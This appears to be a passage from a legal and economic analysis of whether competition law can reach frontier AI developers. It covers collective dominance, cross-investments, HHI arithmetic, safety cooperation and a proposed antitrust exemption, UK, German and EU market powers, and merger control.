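The companies also differ in most of the ways the Commission thinks matter. Google designs its own chips and earns most of its money from advertising, OpenAI relies heavily on chatbot subscriptions, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, so a price that suits one may not suit the others. An authority could try the Commission's alternative, in which smaller firms follow a leader, but it would need to show that they regularly match the leader's price increases. That pattern is hard to find in the public record because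 prices have been falling and the leading model changes often.

The bans on training competitors may be the best candidate for a common policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all forbidden customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. The terms are public and simple enough for companies to match without discussion. They also keep out the outsiders best placed to undercut the group. Under Marinova's test, regulators would consider whether such a ban makes sense for a company that doesn't expect its rivals to have one. It probably does, because a developer that has spent heavily on training has its own reason to stop others from copying the results cheaply, just as a software company forbids copying whatever its competitors do. Not every developer follows the policy. DeepSeek allowed others to train on the answers of its R1 model when it released R1 in January 2025.

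Some conduct is direct evidence of rivalry. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company. Parallel refusals to supply outsiders could be evidence that developers act as a group, but here one leading developer was refusing to help another. Cutting off access can also be a way to punish a company that breaks ranks, but an authority making that argument would need to show what common policy OpenAI had broken.

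On the public evidence, a case based on market structure alone would probably fail, and the pace of releases is the clearest reason. Internal documents could change this if they showed developers delaying a price cut because they expected the others to match it. Regulators relying on investments and partnerships would not need to meet the *Airtours* conditions, but they would have to show that those links lead the developers to act together.

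### Shared monopoly in the United States

American law is less open to such a case, because neither of the Sherman Act's bans, on agreements and on monopolisation by a single firm, covers tacit collusion. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful". Two years later the federal appeals court for California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, refused to combine several petrol sellers' market shares to show that one of them could gain a monopoly.

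The FTC made the best-known attempt to close the gap. In 1972 it accused Kellogg, General Mills, General Foods and Quaker Oats, which together had about 90 percent of sales, of sharing a monopoly in breakfast cereal. Without alleging a secret agreement, it argued that the companies avoided price competition and launched so many brands that a newcomer could not find enough unserved customers to cover its costs. The leading producers had introduced more than 80 brands since 1950. FTC staff wanted to break up the largest companies and make them license their brand names.

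The FTC dropped Quaker Oats from its shared monopoly case against cereal makers in 1978. In 1981 an administrative judge found that the staff had not proved their case against the other companies and treated new brands as a normal form of competition. The commissioners dismissed the case in January 1982, after nearly ten years, and the FTC has not won a shared monopoly case since.

The theory would fit AI in one respect, because the leading developers sell models at several sizes and prices and replace them often, which may leave a newcomer little room. But an American judge would probably be even more willing to treat a better model as competition than a new cereal.

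The FTC ruled that four makers of a lead additive for petrol had used unfair practices, although they had not agreed to use them. Each firm used at least some of a set of practices that made prices easier to predict or discounts more expensive, such as giving customers advance notice of price increases and, chiefly at Du Pont and Ethyl, promising them the lowest price given to anyone. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 1984. It said that without an agreement, the FTC needed evidence that a company had intended to harm competition or had no legitimate business reason of its own for the practice. Published API prices and bans on training competing models would very likely be lawful under that test, so an American case against AI developers would need evidence of an agreement.

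## Investments, partnerships and safety agreements between developers

An authority that cannot prove tacit collusion can look for ties between the firms instead. Frontier developers have many such ties because training a model costs more than a young company can afford, and the companies with the money and chips to help often sell models of their own.

### Who owns and supplies whom

Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI in mid-2026, according to aicentral. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030.

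More is known about Anthropic's investors because the company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. By November its prospectus projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent after the listing and Google 13.7 percent. Amazon had also lent Anthropic billions of dollars through notes it can exchange for shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at 23.8 percent if it exchanged them all. Seven suppliers also agreed to buy $26 billion of new shares. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners committed the remaining $6 billion.

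| Investor | Projected stake in Anthropic | What it sells to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% (23.8% with all notes) | Cloud services and its own chips |
| Google | 13.7% | Cloud services and its own chips |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed, apparently below 5% | Cloud services |
| Nvidia | Not disclosed, apparently below 5% | Chips |

The last two entries are inferred from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, which explains that the prospectus generally does not name holders of less than 5 percent. Microsoft therefore has investments in two competing frontier developers.

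Amazon's and Google's shares give them little say over Anthropic. The shares generally carry no votes, and the founders' company was due to hold 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

The supply contracts may matter more. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers finance some of their own sales, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and chip prices, so outsiders cannot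 judge how demanding the terms are.

### What the British and American authorities found

In 2024 the CMA reported more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Frenemies in the GenAI Playground?* (2024), these deals linked the six companies to model developers, data providers, makers of developer tools and firms that put models into products. The count shows how often the same companies appear but, like Cen and colleagues' network, does not reflect the size of the deals.

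The CMA then examined several of the deals as possible mergers: Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic. None reached an in-depth inquiry. The CMA found Anthropic's British business too small for it to review Amazon's investment. It did not think Google had gained material influence, the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises, over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained a higher level of control, so there was no new merger to review.

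The FTC had more access to the contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers' profits or revenue, as well as some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The investors could also obtain technical and business information that other companies could not.

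FTC staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other companies to get chips and engineers. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who soon became chairman, supported much of the report but dissented from its predictions of possible harm.

Exclusivity has weakened since then, but developers have committed to spending far more with their suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it exchanged exclusivity for a right to match other providers' offers of new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of its cloud services. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

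The FTC's concern about information remains. Google needs to know Anthropic's revenue if payments between them depend on it, and a cloud company can see when a customer orders enough chips for a very large training run. A rival that supplies the chips could learn about a new model months before its release, which would make it easier for the two developers to coordinate slower releases.

### The case that partnerships help competition

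The usual defence of partnerships is that they divide labour efficiently, since Amazon and Google know how to build data centres and Anthropic knows how to train models. Wolters Kluwer cites a finding by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics that a partnership is often the only way for a start-up to get the computing power, money and distribution it needs.

The contracts fit this explanation reasonably well. A data centre built for one laboratory loses much of its value if that laboratory fails or moves elsewhere, so a supplier will want a long commitment. A supplier that also owns shares gains when the laboratory succeeds and may accept more of the risk. Releasing money in stages protects the investor if chips arrive late or sales disappoint.

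The partnerships probably also gave OpenAI a stronger competitor. Anthropic might have raised the same money from investors who sold neither chips nor models, but nobody can verify this. The efficiency argument is a weaker defence of exclusive terms. Amazon made its 2024 investment conditional on becoming Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. This helped Amazon recover the cost of adapting its chips, but it also took business away from other cloud companies.

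In 2024 the European Commission asked companies and other organisations about competition in generative AI, and 121 replied. Seventy percent thought partnerships with large companies had an anti-competitive or mixed effect. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and anyone who saw both benefits and dangers would have answered "mixed".

### How a minority stake changes the HHI

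Suppose B buys 27 percent of A in the invented market, where A has 34 percent of sales and B has 22. The ordinary HHI stays at about 1,993 because the two are still separate firms. But B has less reason to compete with A. If B raises its price and a customer worth $100 in profit moves to A, B receives $27 of that profit through its stake.

In 1986 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI that takes this into account. For a stake b that gives B no influence over A, it is:

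modified HHI = HHI + b × sA × sB

The stake adds 0.27 × 34 × 22, or about 202 points, for a total of about 2,195.

The formula comes from a model in which firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce. In that model, a firm's profit margin is its market share divided by e, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises 1 percent. Without the stake, B's margin would be 22/e. With it, B also takes 27 percent of A's sales into account, so its margin becomes (22 + 0.27 × 34)/e, as if it had about 31 percent of the market. The average of all the firms' margins, weighted by market share, is the modified index divided by e. If e is 2, the stake raises the average margin from about 10 percent to 11 percent, assuming the shares stay the same.

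The result changes dramatically if B controls A:

| Relationship between A and B | Points added | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 1,993 |
| B owns 27% without influence | 202 | 2,195 |
| A and B merge | 1,496 | 3,489 |
| B owns 27% and fully controls A | 2,972 | 4,965 |

A controlling minority stake has a larger effect than a merger because B bears only 27 percent of A's losses. B could make A raise its prices and lose customers to B, and A's other shareholders would bear most of the loss. For a controlling stake, the formula adds (b + 1/b) × sA × sB to the index, where b is B's stake in A and sA and sB are the two firms' market shares. Whether Microsoft controls OpenAI therefore affects the index much more than whether it owns 25 or 30 percent.

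The smaller formula applies to Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic. US agencies' merger presumption uses an increase of more than 100 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Google's 13.7 percent stake would add that much only if Google and Anthropic each had about 27 percent of the market or more. Microsoft's larger stake in OpenAI might add even less, since Microsoft sells few models of its own. If Microsoft had 3 percent of the market and OpenAI had 34 percent, the stake would add about 28 points.

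The modified HHI leaves out the supply contracts, which could matter more to Google than its shares in Anthropic. Suppose a customer leaves Gemini and pays Anthropic $100, of which Anthropic spends $40 on Google's chips and keeps $60 as profit. Google's 13.7 percent share of that profit is $8.22. If Google makes a 30 percent margin on the chips, it earns another $12.

Economists dispute how useful the measure is. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied it to American airlines, many of which have the same large investment funds as shareholders, and estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3 to 7 percent. Critics such as Daniel O'Brien and Keith Waehrer answered that the measure also depends on market shares, which change with prices and costs, so its correlation with fares does not prove that ownership raised them. In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and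 Carola Schenone attributed the correlation to market shares rather than ownership. The simple model behind the measure also fits AI developers poorly, because their products differ in quality and they set prices.

For collective dominance, it matters more whether a stake makes tacit collusion easier. In the earlier example, three developers could each earn $100 million a year by coordinating, while one that undercut the others would earn $300 million once. If the first owns 13.7 percent of the second, coordinating is worth $113.7 million a year to the first, and the lowest discount factor at which it would cooperate falls from 0.667 to 0.621. The other two still need 0.667, so the arrangement is no more stable. Similarly, Google's stake in Anthropic may make Google less inclined to undercut Anthropic without giving OpenAI any new reason not to undercut them both.

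### Cooperation on safety

Frontier developers also cooperate on testing and security. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with no start-up members, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

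Critics worry that companies could use joint safety standards against competitors. As aicentral points out, a developer that helps decide which tests models must pass has some influence over when a rival can release a model. This objection is weak against publishing test results, which leaves each company free to make its own release decisions, but much stronger against an agreement that nobody will release a model until it passes.

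In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all investors in Anthropic. According to a ProMarket analysis published that month, the arrangement could break the US ban on agreements that restrain trade, and AI companies had exaggerated security risks before. Giving a dangerous model to a few trusted users first is a plausible precaution, but a smaller security company left out of the programme would have to compete without the best tool.

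Just Security explains why some companies might want to coordinate such limited releases. Chinese developers have trained their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. If two American companies have similar models and only one limits access, others can still copy the unrestricted model. A joint limit might prevent this, but American courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal regardless of its effects.

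The proposals went further on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), while President Trump dismissed the idea. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down alone. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

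### What the proposed exemption would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced a narrower exemption on 23 July. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let companies share information about six kinds of serious AI risk, including theft by hostile states, help with making weapons and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the restriction.

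Companies relying on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That is a demanding test for firms that would also profit from a delay. But the bill requires only notice, without approval or a waiting period. The notice would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn why the leading models had stopped improving. The bill also does not limit the companies' combined market share, so a group with 90 percent could use the exemption as easily as two start-ups.

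The sponsors' summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that "stays illegal". However, the clause in the bill that names these practices applies only to the part on sharing information, not to the part on joint delays. An open price-fixing deal would still fail the purpose test, but a joint limit on access that happened to shut out a competitor would be a harder case.

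The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version that Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would have given enforcers more power. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have asked a court to stop cooperation it considered unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the Senate bill, once companies have met their burden of proof, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that their agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall.

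Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of the 2026 negotiations, according to Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The Schiff–Banks bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

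Supporters argue that existing law is too uncertain and takes too long to interpret. The Justice Department or the FTC often needs months to assess a project in advance, and company lawyers tend to forbid contact with competitors in the meantime. The director of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that its members had discussed how to detect distillation but not how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. Just Security reports this testimony in an article whose writers helped develop the proposal and advised its sponsors. Their organisation had an interest in describing the legal obstacle as serious, but the companies' caution is plausible because private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

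Several current and former officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

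The Justice Department was reportedly considering new antitrust guidance in September 2026. In 2014, it and the FTC issued similar guidance, assuring companies that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if properly designed. Guidance along those lines would probably cover shared warnings about attacks and faults in models. It would help less with a joint slowdown, which limits what companies produce, and it would not stop private plaintiffs or state officials from suing.

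### Whether these ties could make developers one entity

Under Article 102, ties between firms establish collective dominance only if they lead the firms to act as one. In *Irish Sugar* (1999), the court accepted that the links between a supplier and its distributor gave them a joint dominant position. Irish Sugar owned 51 percent of the distributor's parent company and had representatives on the boards of both the distributor and the parent. The distributor bought all its sugar from Irish Sugar, which paid for the distributor's discounts to customers.

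Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic are much looser than those in *Irish Sugar*. Each holds a small non-voting stake, and Anthropic buys cloud computing from both as well as from Microsoft. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI came closer in 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider. Even then, the two competed for customers, since both sold access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft through its own cloud and OpenAI directly.

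The ownership ties also do not support a case against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a group. Google owns part of Anthropic, but neither is known to own part of OpenAI. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no votes at Anthropic. An authority might find enough links between a pair, such as Google and Anthropic, but it would then have to exclude OpenAI from the combined market share.

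An agreement by all three to delay their best models would be better evidence of collective dominance, because it would set a common policy on the market, as the shipping lines' agreement on freight rates did. Independent evaluators inside each company could help enforce the policy by reporting breaches. The developers might have good safety reasons for the agreement, but under Article 102 those reasons would mainly help them justify their conduct after the authority had found them dominant.

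The European Commission would have little reason to prove collective dominance in order to challenge a safety agreement between developers, because Article 101 already covers agreements that limit technical development. It applies whatever the firms' combined market share, unless the agreement's benefits meet the conditions for an exemption. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had colluded to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could argue that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', would reduce harm. An American antitrust exemption would not protect them in Europe.

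## Powers that do not require a finding of collective dominance

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all banned customers from using their models' answers to train competitors. If each company adopted the ban for its own reasons, there is no agreement for Article 101 to prohibit, and the bans alone do not make the three a collective entity under Article 102. Together, the bans may still make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Legislators in several places have given authorities powers for situations like this, where competition works badly but nobody has provably broken the law.

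### The UK market investigation

A market investigation is an inquiry into a whole market that can lead to binding remedies without a finding that any firm broke the law. Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can start one if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that features of a market prevent, restrict or distort competition. A feature can be part of the market's structure, such as the number of suppliers, or something that sellers or customers do. A group of independent panel members then decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether those features have an "adverse effect on competition". If so, the group chooses remedies for that effect and for the harm it causes customers, such as high prices or slow innovation.

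The British cement investigation is the closest precedent for AI developers. In January 2014 the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, found that the structure of the cement market and the conduct of its three largest producers, Lafarge Tarmac, Cemex and Hanson, led them to coordinate. It did not accuse them of running a cartel. Its evidence included market shares that had barely changed and profit margins that held up even though demand had fallen. It required Lafarge Tarmac to sell a cement plant. In 2016 the CMA banned general letters announcing price rises and delayed the publication of recent production and sales figures, because the letters and figures helped producers follow one another.

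Evidence of coordination would be hard to find among AI developers, whose market shares and prices have changed a great deal. But an inquiry group does not have to show that firms coordinate. It could treat the training bans as a feature of the market without asking why each developer adopted its own, and order the developers to narrow them if customers would have better or cheaper models to choose from without the bans. Before doing so, it would have to weigh the developers' interest in recovering the cost of training.

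Remedies can be drastic. In 2009 the Competition Commission required BAA, which owned seven British airports, to sell three of them. In 2016 the CMA ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other companies, a system known as Open Banking. An equivalent for chatbots might let users move their conversation history to a competitor.

Remedies also go out of date. In August 2026 the CMA proposed to remove 23 of the 33 market remedies it was reviewing, and parts of four others. The 33 made up 60 percent of those in force. Some had lost their purpose because new laws or technology had changed how people buy things. This would probably happen sooner in AI than in package holidays, one of the industries under review.

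The main weakness of this power is that it is slow. According to Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime*, a preliminary market study and a full investigation can together take more than three years. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent in about that time, so a remedy designed for the firms that led at the start might suit the market badly by the end.

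In January 2026 the government proposed a single process that would usually take 18 to 24 months. The law firm Linklaters questioned whether the CMA could deliver a remedy as large as Open Banking that quickly. According to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026), the new prime minister's administration appears to have since shelved the bill containing this proposal. The bill would also have replaced the independent panel with committees of the CMA's board, and critics had objected to losing the panel's "fresh pair of eyes".

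### Section 32f of the German competition act

Germany gave the Bundeskartellamt a similar power in November 2023. Under section 32f of the competition act, the authority must first complete an inquiry into a sector. It can then declare that there is a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition" in one or more markets and impose remedies on the firms that contribute substantially to it. It may do so only if its other powers seem unlikely to solve the problem effectively and permanently.

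The act gives four examples of a malfunctioning:

- one or more firms have market power as sellers or buyers;
- newcomers cannot easily enter, or customers cannot easily switch;
- firms behave uniformly or coordinate;
- a supplier can cut competitors off from inputs or customers.

A malfunctioning of competition counts as continuing if it has existed permanently or repeatedly for three years and nothing suggests that it will very probably end within the next two. AI developers could argue that this condition is not met, because the ranking of companies has changed within three years and a two-year forecast is close to guesswork. The Bundeskartellamt could reply that, on Du's figures, the combined share of the four largest developers has stayed high while their ranking changed.

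The remedies include access to data or networks, changes to contracts, and a ban on disclosing information that encourages parallel conduct. Such a ban would suit private announcements of future prices better than public API price lists, because customers need those lists to compare developers.

The Bundeskartellamt can order a company to sell part of its business only if the company is dominant or has "paramount significance" across markets, a status it has given to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. If the asset sells for less than an auditor's valuation, the state must pay the company half of the difference. For an asset valued at €1 billion and sold for €600 million, that is €200 million. The company does not have to sell for less than half of the valuation.

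Critics object that the state can take away property a firm acquired lawfully. The strongest reply is that tacit collusion breaks no law either, so an authority limited to punishing offences could never deal with it. Authorities have little experience with these powers so far. The Bundeskartellamt opened its first section 32f case in March 2025, on wholesale fuel, where published price quotations may make coordination easier. Fuel is a uniform product with a long record of prices, so the case will give only limited guidance about AI.

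### Joint market power in telecoms

European telecoms regulators can impose duties on several firms at once, but they need a finding much like collective dominance. Under the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, a firm has "significant market power" if, alone or jointly with others, it holds a position equivalent to dominance. The European Commission's guidelines for assessing joint power use essentially the *Airtours* conditions.

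Telecoms regulators must still identify firms with significant market power, but they can impose duties on those firms without finding an abuse. The regulator looks ahead over the next few years and asks whether a market has high and lasting barriers to entry, shows no sign of becoming competitive, and has problems that ordinary competition law cannot solve. If so, it defines the market, identifies the firms with significant power and sets their duties, which may include opening their networks to competitors, treating everyone alike or limiting their wholesale prices. It must normally repeat the analysis every five years.

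Spain used this power successfully. In 2006 its regulator found that the three mobile operators, Telefónica, Vodafone and Amena, jointly had significant market power and required them to give other companies access to their networks on reasonable terms. Companies without their own networks then entered the market, and the regulator lifted the requirement in 2017. The Dutch regulator found in 2018 that KPN and VodafoneZiggo jointly dominated fixed networks, but a court annulled the decision in 2020 because the regulator had not sufficiently proved joint power.

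Regulators cannot apply these rules to AI developers today because the code covers communications networks and services. If legislators copied the system for AI, regulators would still have to prove joint power, which is its hardest step. This would probably be harder with several developers who keep replacing their products than in the Dutch case, which involved two firms whose cables reach almost every home.

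### The general power that the EU proposed and dropped

In June 2020 the European Commission opened a consultation on a "new competition tool" that would have worked much like a British market investigation. One version would have applied only to dominant firms. Another would have let the Commission act against structural problems in any industry, such as concentrated markets where tacit collusion was likely, particularly where algorithms made prices more transparent. The Commission could have imposed remedies but not fines, and customers could not have used its findings to claim damages, because it would not have found that anyone broke the law.

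Many businesses opposed the idea, and some lawyers doubted that the EU treaties allowed the Commission to reshape a market without finding an infringement. In December 2020 the Commission combined the project with its planned rules for large online platforms in a single proposal, the Digital Markets Act. The proposal kept the term "market investigation", but only for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether a company is a gatekeeper or whether the law should cover a new service.

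Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, revived the broader idea in his 2024 report on Europe's economy and named tacit collusion as one of the problems it should address. The EU has not adopted the idea, so it has no general power to act against a few frontier developers merely because their market has become too concentrated.

### Gatekeepers and the thresholds that define them

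The Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for a service if it meets these conditions:

- The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value averaging at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states.
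- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that meets these thresholds can argue that it is not a gatekeeper. After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that does not meet them, as it proposes to do with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

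None of these conditions concerns market share or what other companies do. Three assistants with 40 million EU users each would all fall below the user threshold, although together they might serve 120 million people. Lawmakers chose this design so that the Commission could act quickly. The duties govern what one company can do with its own service, such as ranking its own products first, so the Commission can apply them without defining a market or comparing rivals' behaviour.

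The Commission still has to justify the designation of each service. In June 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's designation of Meta's Facebook Messenger but ruled that its decision on Facebook Marketplace "lacks sufficient reasoning", according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026). The Commission had already released Marketplace from the rules.

By the autumn of 2026, the Commission had fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million under the DMA, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*.

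### Whether AI assistants fall within the DMA

The European Commission published its first official assessment of the Digital Markets Act, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), on 28 April 2026. The review counts seven gatekeepers with 23 services, none of which is a stand-alone chatbot, and concludes that the law does not need revision. The Commission's questions and answers on the review add that the designation criteria will not change.

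According to the Commission, the rules already cover an AI feature that is an integral part of a designated service. This seems to include the AI summaries in Google's search engine. A separate AI service needs its own designation, and the Commission will examine whether some of these services are virtual assistants.

The law defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. A chatbot that only writes answers does not obviously fit, but one that books a table through a restaurant's website probably does. ICLE argues that stand-alone AI applications escape the law, however important they become, unless they fit an existing category. It notes that scholars disagree on whether the Commission can stretch the categories or needs new legislation. Models sold through an API fit even less well. They resemble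 cloud services in some respects, but the Commission has not designated any model on that basis.

The Commission might proceed as it did under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which deals mainly with illegal content and risks to the public. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that act. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the act's threshold of 45 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

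The two laws define a search engine in similar terms, and the DMA uses the same figure of 45 million users. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search function in October 2024, so it cannot yet have met the DMA's thresholds for the required three years. To designate ChatGPT as a search engine before it does, the Commission would have to rely on an investigation.

The DMA may help some frontier developers. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must let competing AI services work with Android and share search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that, under a binding decision in July, chatbots with search functions can qualify for that data. OpenAI might benefit. An authority worried about Google alone would welcome these measures, but they could leave the leading developers' combined share as high as before.

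### Strategic market status in the UK

The UK's system has applied since January 2025 and, like the DMA, designates companies individually. The CMA can give a company strategic market status in a "digital activity" if the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The company must also have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion. There is no market-share threshold. The CMA must look at least five years ahead, and designations last five years.

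After designating a company, the CMA can set rules for its conduct or order broader changes to promote competition. This is more flexible than the DMA, which gives every gatekeeper the same basic list of duties, but the CMA has to justify each new requirement.

In 2025 the CMA described Google and Apple's control of mobile platforms as an effective duopoly, but that October it designated each company separately, based on its own market power. This method works when each firm has customers who rarely leave. If three AI developers had similar shares and none had much power without the others, none would qualify for designation, even though customers might face high prices from all three.

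When the CMA designated Google in search, it included the AI features in search results but left out the Gemini assistant. In June 2026 it required Google to let publishers keep their content out of those AI features, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA has also proposed designating Microsoft in business software, and says it would examine whether competing AI tools can compete on equal terms with Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and other Microsoft programs. Microsoft rejects the CMA's view and says its products work alongside competitors'. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

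### Merger control and its thresholds

Merger control allows an authority to act before a group of firms gains joint power. Since 2004 the European Commission has been able to block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, even if the new company would not be dominant and the remaining companies would not coordinate. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 in a case about the proposed merger of O2 and Three, which would have reduced the number of British mobile networks from four to three. It also held that the Commission has to show only that harm is more likely than not. The Commission could therefore block a merger between two of four frontier developers without proving tacit collusion.

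The Commission can usually review a merger only if the companies' turnover is high enough. The main threshold requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two companies with EU turnover above €250 million each. A young AI company may have valuable technology and skilled staff but very little revenue, so a large competitor can buy it without reaching the threshold.

Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips. Run:ai's sales were too small for the deal to trigger automatic review by the Commission or any EU country. Italy can call in smaller deals that may harm competition, and in 2024 it asked the Commission to examine this one. The Commission approved it without conditions that December because it did not expect Nvidia to make its chips incompatible with competing software.

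Nvidia nevertheless took the Commission to court. CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai* reports that the company argues the Commission should have refused Italy's request. Nvidia relies on the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling against referrals from authorities that cannot review a deal themselves. Italy could review the deal under its call-in power, but Nvidia says that power is too loosely defined and leaves too much to the authority's discretion. No judgment in the case, T-15/25, is known as of early December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may lose its main way of reviewing small AI deals, because Denmark, Ireland and several other countries rely on similar call-in powers.

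American law has less of this gap because companies must generally report purchases above a price threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face is far above it. In late October 2026 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). CNBC separately confirmed an inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the department has not said whether it will object.

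The deal adds little to Nvidia's share of the chip market, and Hugging Face does not compete with frontier developers for most customers. The deal matters to those developers because Hugging Face distributes the open-weight models that limit what closed developers can charge. Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it gains when they do well. But it also sells chips to whoever runs open-weight models, so it has good reason to keep those models plentiful. The more immediate risk is that Hugging Face could begin to favour models and tools that work best on Nvidia's hardware, which would harm competing chip makers. Nvidia says the platform will continue to support other companies' chips.

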